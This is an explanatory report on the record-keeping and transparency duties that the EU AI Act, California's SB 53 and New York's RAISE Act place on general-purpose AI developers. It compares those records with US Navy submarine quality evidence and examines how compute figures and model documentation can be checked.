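# Legal documentation and record-keeping duties for general-purpose AI models

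## Which AI developers must keep records, and for whom?

Documentation duties for general-purpose AI models require the companies behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to record how they built and tested their models, and to show part of that record to others. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the broadest set of duties. California followed with SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December. Before these laws, each developer decided what to record and what to publish. Under all three, the developer still writes the record, which raises the question of whether anyone else can check it.

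### How developers build, measure and describe a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make its predictions more accurate. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on narrower material, such as answers that people have rated.

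Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13), or roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. Legal texts call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the figure is a total rather than a rate per second.

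Compute measures how much work went into a model but is only a rough guide to what the model can do. To assess its abilities, developers run evaluations, in which they give the model a set of tasks, score the answers and record the results. Some evaluations measure skill at programming or biology. In others, testers attack the model's safeguards to try to extract, for example, instructions for making a weapon. A score depends on the exact version of the model, the wording of the tasks, the tools the model had and how many attempts it got, so an outsider can learn little from the score alone.

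Companies published test results for their models long before any law required them to. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a "model card", a short document giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. OpenAI published a longer document, a "system card", with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the risks that its staff and outside experts had found and the safeguards it had added. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and the makeup of its training data, citing competition and safety. Companies also chose when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 and published its model card in April.

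The American laws grew out of this practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine state, international and industry schemes, finds that the more demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. The nine schemes include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

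### Which models and developers the laws cover

The EU AI Act puts the duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply wherever the provider has its offices and whether or not it charges for the model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

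"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission offers a rough test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations. A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act.

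A second, stricter tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the tier. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If not, they apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

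In California, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A rich parent company therefore cannot keep a laboratory under the revenue limit by placing it in a small subsidiary. New York uses the same computing and revenue thresholds.

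Three invented developers show how the thresholds sort real ones.

A start-up in Lisbon trains the 8-billion-parameter model from the example above, using about 7 × 10^23 operations, and sells access to it. The start-up is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model and must prepare the EU's basic set of documents. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights, architecture and usage information public, it would not need the technical file or the documentation for companies that build on the model. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The American laws do not apply to the start-up.

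A large electronics company in Seoul trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and lets anyone in Europe download it. That much compute puts the model in the EU's systemic-risk tier, where the open-source exemption no longer applies. Because the company is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. It has no duties in California or New York because of this model, even if its revenue is tens of billions of dollars, since the revenue test applies only to developers that meet the compute test.

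If a laboratory in San Francisco with $300 million in revenue last year began a training run planned to reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer under California law when the run started, even with no product to sell. California would require it to publish a report when it released the model. It would not have to write and publish a frontier AI framework, the company-wide account of how it handles catastrophic risk, because its revenue is below $500 million. That duty would apply if a conglomerate with $40 billion in revenue took control of the laboratory, because their revenues would be combined. Under EU law, the laboratory would be a provider of a model with systemic risk once it offered the model in the EU, regardless of its revenue.

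Many businesses adapt someone else's model instead of training their own, and the EU rules mostly don't apply to them. The European Commission interprets the rules to mean that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even then, it must document only the changes and the new training data.

The laws also differ on unreleased models. The EU definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a model that a company runs only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. In California, a large frontier developer's framework must cover its internal use of frontier models. These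 rules matter in practice because the leading laboratories hold stronger models than the ones they sell.

Compute is a convenient threshold because developers can calculate it before training a model, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested. But hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year and becomes a worse guide to which are the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Leaving it unchanged helps anyone who wants records, because more developers have to produce the fuller set.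 However, the tier stops identifying the most capable models, and the Commission may spend its time on providers arguing to leave the tier. California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

### Four audiences for a record

A developer's records can serve four audiences. The first is the people who wrote them, who may need them to trace a fault or repeat a test. Outsiders learn nothing from records kept in the developer's own files unless someone has the right to ask for them. The second audience is companies that build on the model, which the EU calls downstream providers. A firm making a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, for example, has to know what the underlying model can and cannot do. The third is the regulator, and the fourth is the public, including researchers, journalists and competitors.

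The EU Act requires records for all four groups, though not equally. California and New York mainly require developers to inform the public, and also to report serious incidents to the state.

*Article 53* of the EU's rules, also in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider outside the open-source exemption to draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider keeps it in its own files and submits it only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it. The article also mentions national authorities, but according to the Commission's FAQ, in practice they make their requests through the AI Office. Officials must treat whatever they obtain as confidential.

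Model providers must make a separate, less detailed set of documents available to downstream providers without waiting for a regulator to intervene, though they may withhold trade secrets. Under Article 53, the public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training, written to the AI Office's template. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as one way to comply, goes a little further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep their model documentation for at least ten years, and the code encourages but does not require them to publish it. For models with systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a safety and security report before release.

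California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the main documents on their websites. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large frontier developers must also publish their framework. These documents resemble system cards, but developers can no longer skip them or publish them weeks late. SB 53 does not require anything like the EU's technical file, which a regulator can request.

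The most detailed record is available to the fewest people. The public can read a transparency report but not the test logs behind it. An official in Brussels can request much more but may not share it. Objective quality evidence is a statement of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Whether either document qualifies depends partly on who holds the underlying material.

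### When the duties begin

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties, including with fines |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

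In the first year, providers had to comply with the EU duties, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. During that time it worked with companies, and it promised to assume that code signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Some confusion about these dates comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes in its updated timeline.

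The Omnibus did not move any of the three EU dates in the table. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, the chapter on general-purpose models still applies from 2 August 2025, the article on fines for their providers still applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, and providers of older models still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus also added a deadline of 2 December 2026 that mentions general-purpose AI systems, but it concerns the transparency rules for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, not model documentation. A provider whose model reached the EU market in July 2025 can therefore lawfully still be without a complete technical file for it in December 2026, while a model released a month later has needed one since its release.

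## What makes a record evidence that others can check?

A technical file can be complete and on time but contain little that anyone could check. Engineers who build dangerous machinery faced this problem decades before AI developers did. The US Navy requires objective quality evidence in SUBSAFE, the programme it set up in 1963 to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. This evidence can be in numbers or words, as long as someone can verify the observations, measurements or tests behind it.

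### What the Navy asks for

SUBSAFE began with the loss of USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave the Navy's account to a congressional committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the work did not delay the ship. About 14% of those joints were below standard, which suggests more than 400 across the whole submarine. The exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt spray shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air pipes used to empty the ballast tanks.

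The ultrasound results were specific measurements that another inspector could have repeated. But the inspection could not delay the ship, and about 2,850 joints went to sea without an ultrasound test.

SUBSAFE requires evidence before a submarine can go to sea. Sullivan, whose office was responsible for the programme's technical requirements, distinguished between two kinds of document. Drawings, system diagrams and manuals describe the submarine, and the Navy keeps them current throughout its life. Objective quality evidence is the records people create as they do the work, such as weld forms, assembly records and pressure test forms. The worker signs to certify that the job met the requirements. Sullivan said that without this evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

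People independent of the work then review the records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the file to a certifying official. A technical expert and a safety office representative must be in the room, and either can stop the process until someone resolves their concern. Both belong to separate parts of the organisation from the manager, who has a budget and a schedule to meet. Auditors also compare a sample of the records with the equipment on board and visit shipyards to watch work in progress.

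These reviewers work within the Navy's own system, and the public never sees the weld forms. A record can therefore be checked without being public, as long as the person checking it does not answer to the person who wrote it.

### Looser definitions

Other fields use similar words for much weaker records. ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". ERA's *Objective evidence*, an entry in the EU railway agency's glossary, reproduces the definition with its two notes. The notes state that the evidence can come from observation, measurement, testing or "other means", and that evidence for an audit generally consists of relevant, verifiable information. The definition does not require a signature or set a storage period. CAA's *GM 21.B.225(a) Objective evidence*, guidance from the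 UK's aviation regulator, is closer to the Navy's wording because it requires verifiable observations, measurements or tests, but it accepts interview answers as a source.

NASA's *Objective Evidence*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, uses the term for any documented fact showing that a software safety or assurance specialist performed or confirmed an activity. An email can be enough, and so can meeting minutes with a list of attendees. One of NASA's examples is a short note that a plan for independent testing is still in draft, with its expected completion date. The note helps a manager run a project but gives almost no information about whether the software works.

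Under a much stricter item on the same page, specialists must confirm that the project keeps the procedures, scripts, results and data needed to repeat its unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Another engineer could use that material to run the tests again. NASA calls both the note and the test data "objective evidence", so readers can't rely on that label to judge whether a document is checkable.

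### The records behind one valve

ASC, the company that built and maintains Australia's Collins-class submarines, has a list of more than 40 items that it can require from suppliers. ASC's *Objective Quality Evidence Definitions* (2022) makes it possible to follow the paperwork for a single part. Suppose that a foundry casts a bronze valve for a seawater pipe and repairs a flaw in it by welding. The metal comes from batch B-2291, and the finished valve has the serial number 0417. The order could call for these records:

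| Record | What it contains | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical analysis report | Composition of batch B-2291 | A testing laboratory, preferably accredited |
| Mechanical test report | Measured properties of the batch, such as strength | An accredited laboratory |
| Heat treatment record | Statement that the batch went through the required process | The supplier |
| Weld statement | Statement that the welding and its inspection followed an approved standard | The supplier |
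| Ultrasonic or X-ray report | Results of a search for hidden flaws | Qualified technicians at an accredited laboratory |
| Pressure test certificate | Maximum pressure, fluid, duration and result for valve 0417 | The supplier |
| Calibration certificate | Confirmation that the test instruments were accurate | An accredited laboratory |

ASC does not specify which of the supplier's employees must sign. Under SUBSAFE, the person who did the work must sign. When someone later repairs a certified system, the people who authorised and certified the repair must also sign.

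The batch and serial numbers link the documents to the metal. The foundry marks the serial number permanently on the valve and copies it exactly onto the documents, including any spaces. An inspector holding the valve can then find the strength test for its metal. If a batch is bad, the inspector can also find the other valves made from it.

Some of these records are much easier to check than others. A pressure test certificate gives figures that a second test could contradict, while a heat treatment record may be only a sentence stating that the treatment took place. For some parts, ASC keeps the background documents, and the Australian government receives only a certificate of conformance, in which the supplier declares that the item meets the order.

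If the pressure certificate for valve 0417 went missing, the US Navy would have no basis under its rules for certifying that part of the submarine. The shipyard could test the valve again. A lost heat treatment record is harder to replace because nobody can observe the original treatment again, so engineers might have to test metal from the same batch or scrap the valve. The remaining option is a waiver, which requires an expert with formal authority over that technical area to identify the risk and decide that it is acceptable. The waiver documents the exception, and Sullivan counts it as objective quality evidence too.

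False records are more dangerous than missing ones because the file looks complete. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which cast steel parts for US Navy submarines, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying test results for decades. The metallurgist went to prison, and the company agreed to pay $10.9 million to settle civil claims. The Navy had accepted the foundry's certificates for years, and the fraud came to light only in 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed alterations on the underlying test cards.

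### Five questions to ask of any record

These cases suggest five questions that apply as well to a record about an AI model as to one about a valve:

1. Does it state a specific fact or measurement?
2. Does it refer to a requirement that the thing tested can pass or fail?
3. Does someone keep the underlying data unaltered, and for how long?
4. Can anyone other than its maker obtain it, and inspect or repeat the test?
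5. What happens if it is false or missing?

Suppose an AI developer writes, "We tested the model thoroughly." The sentence contains no measurement or requirement and identifies no data, so a regulator who wanted to check it would not know which files to ask for. Even a law against false statements would have little effect, because a court would first have to decide what "thoroughly" meant.

Suppose the developer reports a test on version 3.1 of the model. On 14 March its staff gave the model 400 requests for help with making a nerve agent, three times each, with web search switched off. Two chemists read the 1,200 answers and found usable help in 9 of them. The developer's limit for release was 12 such answers. It will keep the requests, answers and chemists' marks for ten years under a file number listed in the report.

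This record includes a measurement, a pass mark and the location where the data should be. The version number identifies the model, as the serial number identified the valve. A checksum, a short code computed from the model's files, would identify the model better. It changes if anyone alters the parameters, whereas a developer can update a model without changing its name.

The EU's code of practice sets a minimum of ten years for keeping model documentation. That is more than enough for a model that its developer withdraws after two years, but it may be too short for a model that anyone can download, since copies can stay in use indefinitely. The Navy avoids this problem by tying the storage period to the life of the submarine.

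The law and the developer's contracts determine who may see the logs and what the penalty is for inventing them, however precisely the report is worded. If a regulator can obtain the logs, the report is evidence that the regulator can check. Readers who cannot obtain them have only the developer's account of its own model.

Repeating the test also takes more care with a model than with a valve. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. If the true rate of usable help is 0.75%, or 9 in 1,200, and each answer is independent, a second run of 1,200 would usually find between 6 and 12 usable answers. About one run in eight would find more than 12, and so fail, even though the model had not changed. A second tester who counted 14 would therefore not have shown that the first count was false. The tester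 needs to know the number of attempts and the model's settings, as well as the score, to tell a false result from ordinary variation.

### An accurate record is not proof of safety

A record could do well on all five questions and still describe an unsafe model. Sullivan was careful to limit the claims made for submarines. Objective quality evidence is proof that people took deliberate steps to comply with the requirements, and SUBSAFE as a whole offers "maximum reasonable assurance" only that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Similarly, an accurate count of a model's answers about nerve agents doesn't show whether the model would help someone break into a bank.

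The requirements may also be wrong. The Navy found that the Thresher's problems included deficient specifications, along with poor shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. An accurate certificate that a part met a deficient specification would not have protected the crew.

The Navy lost far fewer submarines under SUBSAFE. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. These figures do not show how much the records contributed, because the Navy introduced new design rules, control of materials and audits at the same time.

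The programme also had problems in the 1980s, when audits found discrepancies and several components failed. Senior experts then reviewed the work and found that past success had made people complacent, and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. A signature on a form is weaker evidence when the person signing no longer takes the requirement seriously, and someone who reads only the form may not be able to tell.

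### When nobody agrees on the pass mark

The comparison with submarines is weak because model behaviour has no agreed tolerance of the kind that exists for welds. Engineers have long experience of how metal fails, so they can set a limit on the size of a flaw and justify it. Nobody understands language models that well. A model that refuses 400 requests may answer the next one because the user worded it differently. People also disagree about how many usable answers on nerve agents would be too many, and some would say one. In the example, the developer chose the limit of 12 itself, so a pass can look like an engineering result when it reflects the company's opinion about acceptable risk.

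This is a good reason to distrust the limit, but chemists can still check whether the count of 9 is correct. Two who disagree about whether 9 is acceptable can read the answers and agree that the count was 9. Because the requests are on file, a third chemist who thinks they were too easy can point to the ones that should have been harder.

NASA limits the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical code, a count of the independent paths through it, to 15. Code that scores 16 is not necessarily dangerous, and developers may exceed the limit if they write a risk assessment explaining why the code has to be so complex and why they cannot simplify it. A reviewer can then check the number and dispute the reasons.

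That works less well when the developer controls the limit. In the Navy, a programme manager who needs to deliver a submarine on time cannot relax a technical requirement, because someone else makes that decision. An AI developer often sets the requirement, runs the test and decides whether to release the model. It could find usable help in 11 answers and only then set the limit at 12. If it had to write down the limit and the date before testing, and keep that note with the results, a reviewer could at least see whether the limit had changed.

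## What must every provider document under the EU AI Act?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a technical file for the AI Office, documentation for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical file, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation for those companies. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change either annex, so the lists that lawmakers agreed in 2024 still apply.

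### What the annexes require

The first section of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires the technical file to begin with a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The provider must then describe in more detail the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the data, including its source, its quantity and how the provider selected and cleaned it. The file must also state the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumption. A provider that did not measure energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources.

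All this applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small provider can therefore write less, but the annex does not specify how much less.

Companies that build on the model receive less documentation. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to tell the maker of a medical chatbot, for example, what the underlying model is for, how to connect it to other software, how much text it accepts at once, and what type of data it was trained on. The annex does not cover training compute, energy use or the reasons for design choices. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documentation to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. However, Annex XII does not list test results, and the chatbot maker cannot tell from a parameter count how often the model gives a wrong dose.

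The rules for the technical file have a similar gap. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 53(1)(a) requires the file to include the model's evaluation results, but Annex XI mentions these results only in its second section, which applies to models with systemic risk. Providers of other models must record their results without an official list of what to test or what details to include.

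### Who receives each part of the form

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form. Signatories may fill it in or record the same information another way. Crosses beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. National authorities supervise high-risk products such as hiring software, and may need information about the model inside a product when another company made that model.

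| Group of fields | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it modifies, proof of authenticity | Same | Same, without proof of authenticity |
| Architecture | Short description, and number of parameters to two significant figures | Short description and a size range | Short description and a size range |
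| Distribution | Channels, level of access, licence, extra assets such as code | Channels, level of access, licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, extra assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable products | Same | Same, plus instructions and any hardware or software they need |
| Training process | Main steps, design choices and reasons | Same | Nothing |
| Data | Type, origin, cleaning, selection, checks for bias and unsuitable sources, and amount to two significant figures | Same, with the amount to one significant figure | Type, origin and cleaning |
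| Compute | Operations to two significant figures, training days, chip-days, method of measurement | Order of magnitude, a range of months, method of measurement | Nothing |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours for training, operations for a sample task, methods of measurement | Same | Nothing |

The ranges are so wide that a downstream provider might learn only that a model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, although Annex XII lists the number of parameters, not a range.

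To prove a model's authenticity, a provider that distributes the model's files can give a secure hash, which is a kind of checksum. A provider that offers the model only as an online service can give the service's web address instead, but this is much weaker proof because the provider can replace the model without changing the address.

Most of the form's descriptive fields have a recommended length, and these lengths total about 3,000 words. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the main stages of training and 200 for the provider's methods of dealing with bias in the data. The form has no field for evaluation results.

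### Keeping the file and handing it over

Three measures in the code govern how signatories handle this information. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market, update it when the facts change, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. Article 53 sets no storage period. Keeping old versions lets an official see when a figure changed, but the ten years run from the model's release, not the document's date. A provider that corrected its compute figure nine years after release could therefore delete the uncorrected version a year later.

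Measure 1.2 requires signatories to publish contact details for requests and give downstream providers the fields marked for them. A downstream provider can also ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, and the signatory must normally answer within 14 days. The chatbot maker could therefore ask for test results on medical questions, though the signatory can still invoke trade secrets.

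The AI Office sets the deadlines for its requests. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task, so an official cannot collect every provider's complete form in case it proves useful later. Anyone who receives the information must keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories control the documentation for quality and integrity, protect it from "unintended alterations", and retain it "as evidence of compliance" with the Act. The wording resembles that of quality assurance, but the measure is much looser than the US Navy's rules for submarines. It does not require the engineer who took a measurement to sign for it, or anyone outside the project to review it. It encourages signatories to follow technical standards but does not name any. It covers the documented information but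 does not expressly require providers to keep the training logs from which they took their figures.

### Working out the compute figure

The compute field shows how much depends on those logs. Suppose that a provider trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training takes

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

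which is 10% below the threshold of 10^25 for the systemic-risk tier. Some months later the provider trains the same model on another 2.5 trillion tokens, mostly programming problems. This adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The provider now has to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

The AI Office would first see 9.0 × 10^24 on the form. National authorities would receive only an order of magnitude, and the form does not specify whether to report 9.0 × 10^24 as 10^24 or round it up to 10^25.

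The total also depends on what the provider counts. The European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) include the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even if the provider discards most of it. Suppose that 0.6 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens were synthetic, and that the provider got them by having a model of the same size write 6 trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 before any later training, which is over the threshold, so a provider that counted only the training itself would have put the model in the wrong tier.

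The guidelines do not count safety tests, failed experiments or the generation of publicly available synthetic data toward a model's total. They also exclude the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model is trained on, so a provider can give the smaller model some of the benefit of a very large training run without adding that run to its total.

Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. For a reported figure of 9.0 × 10^24, that allows a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which extends past the 10^25 threshold.

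In a second method, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, ran for 53 days at 40% of peak, they performed about 9.1 × 10^24 operations, close to the first estimate. At 45%, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, this share varies greatly with the task, the hardware and the software, so an outsider cannot safely assume a typical value.

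An official with only the completed form could not tell whether the model crosses the 10^25 threshold. The 5,000 chips ran for a total of 265,000 chip-days, which the provider may round to 3 × 10^5. Using that figure and 40% of peak speed, the official would calculate 1.03 × 10^25, so rounding alone would put the model over the threshold.

Multiplying parameters by tokens can underestimate training compute, because the form records the size of the dataset and developers sometimes train on the same data repeatedly. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion in all, so using the size of the dataset would give an answer 164 times too low. The formula also fits only models that use all their parameters for every token, and many large models use only a fraction of them.

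To check the figure properly, the official would need records that training normally produces:

| What the official has to establish | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The model's configuration file and a saved copy of its weights |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | The log of data read at each training step |
| Chips used and for how long | The scheduling records of the computing cluster, and bills if the provider rented it |
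| Share of peak speed | The log of tokens processed per second |
| Later training of the same model | Saved weights from the end of the first run and the start of the next, with matching checksums |
| Synthetic data | Generation logs, including text that the provider discarded |

The bills are especially useful because another company issues them. Electricity readings from a rented data centre have the same advantage. The provider produces all the other records in the table, but those records should agree with one another, and inventing a consistent set for a 53-day run would be harder than changing one number on a form.

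A provider can honestly report less computation than its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and the Commission leaves these repeats out of the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An official who relied on the chips' counters might suspect a false report even though the provider had followed the rules.

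Logs of declared runs also do not reveal runs the provider left out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up all verified uses of a data centre's chips and comparing the total with its capacity, to see whether enough is left over for a hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would count operations as the chips performed them and attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result. An auditor could trace the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting point and add them up.

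Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure compute and energy, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Where the Commission has not prescribed a method, providers describe their own on the form.

### Which fields are facts and which are descriptions

Compute is one of the better fields on the form because it has a definite value. So do the number of parameters, the amount of data, the release dates, the training time, the maximum input size, the hash and the megawatt-hours used in training. Someone with the right file, log or meter reading could show that an entry was wrong. Anyone with access to the model can test the maximum input size without the provider's help.

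The intended uses, the reasons for design choices and the general account of the training process are descriptions that can help an official understand the model and decide what to ask for next. An official could compare the stated reasons with emails or design documents from the time, but the form does not require them.

The fields on data quality can be only partly checked. If a provider writes that it "used automated filters to remove illegal content", an official could look in the provider's code to confirm that the filters existed. To learn whether they worked, the official would need two numbers that the form does not require: how many documents the filters removed, and how many they missed in a sample that people had checked by hand.

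Hardly any field sets a standard that the model must meet. Training compute has legal thresholds, but a provider can report any amount of energy use and any method of looking for bias, or no method at all, and the entry will still be complete. The provider can enter "N/A" for energy if the company that supplied the computing power withheld the necessary information, as long as the provider explains what is missing.

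The code requires providers to keep the form for ten years, but not the logs behind it. Only the AI Office and, through it, national authorities can request the most detailed entries. An auditor could check a number by rerunning a short part of the training from saved weights, if the provider had kept them, but nobody is likely to repeat a whole run that took 5,000 chips nearly two months. A false or missing entry can lead to a fine under the Act, but the AI Office has to discover it first, and for most of the form that means requesting material the form does not contain.

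### Open models and providers outside the code

The European Commission strictly interprets the open-source exemption from the technical file and the documentation for other companies. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, makes users buy support to run the model, or offers it only on its own website with advertising. It may sell optional extras, such as a premium version, as long as the open version remains fully usable. It must also publish enough about the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements for others to use it.

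The exemption replaces documentation with access to the model. Anyone can download an open model and test it, which documentation alone does not allow. But the weights do not show how much computing power or energy was used to train the model. *VERA* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models. It presents a tool for organisations that assess language models before using them. The tool measures the energy used in an organisation's own tests, because the organisation may be unable to observe the energy used in training.

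Providers that have not signed the voluntary code must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission that they do so by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines expect them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for example by comparing them one by one with the code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes from the August 2026 requests that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

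The code of practice is a stopgap until formal European standards exist. By its own terms, it is a guide to compliance, and signing it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies. A provider that followed a formal standard would be in a stronger position, because the law would presume that it complied with whatever the standard covered.

### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into general information, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model in the EU. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

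The public receives much less detail than the AI Office. For the model in the compute example, the form would give 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and the summary would give "more than 10 trillion". The next range down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so models trained on 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens would fall into the same range. Providers do not have to disclose how they mixed their sources.

How much they must disclose about each source depends on how they obtained it:

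- Providers name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rights holders, they state only that they have such licences and what type of data these cover.
- They name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describe them in general terms.
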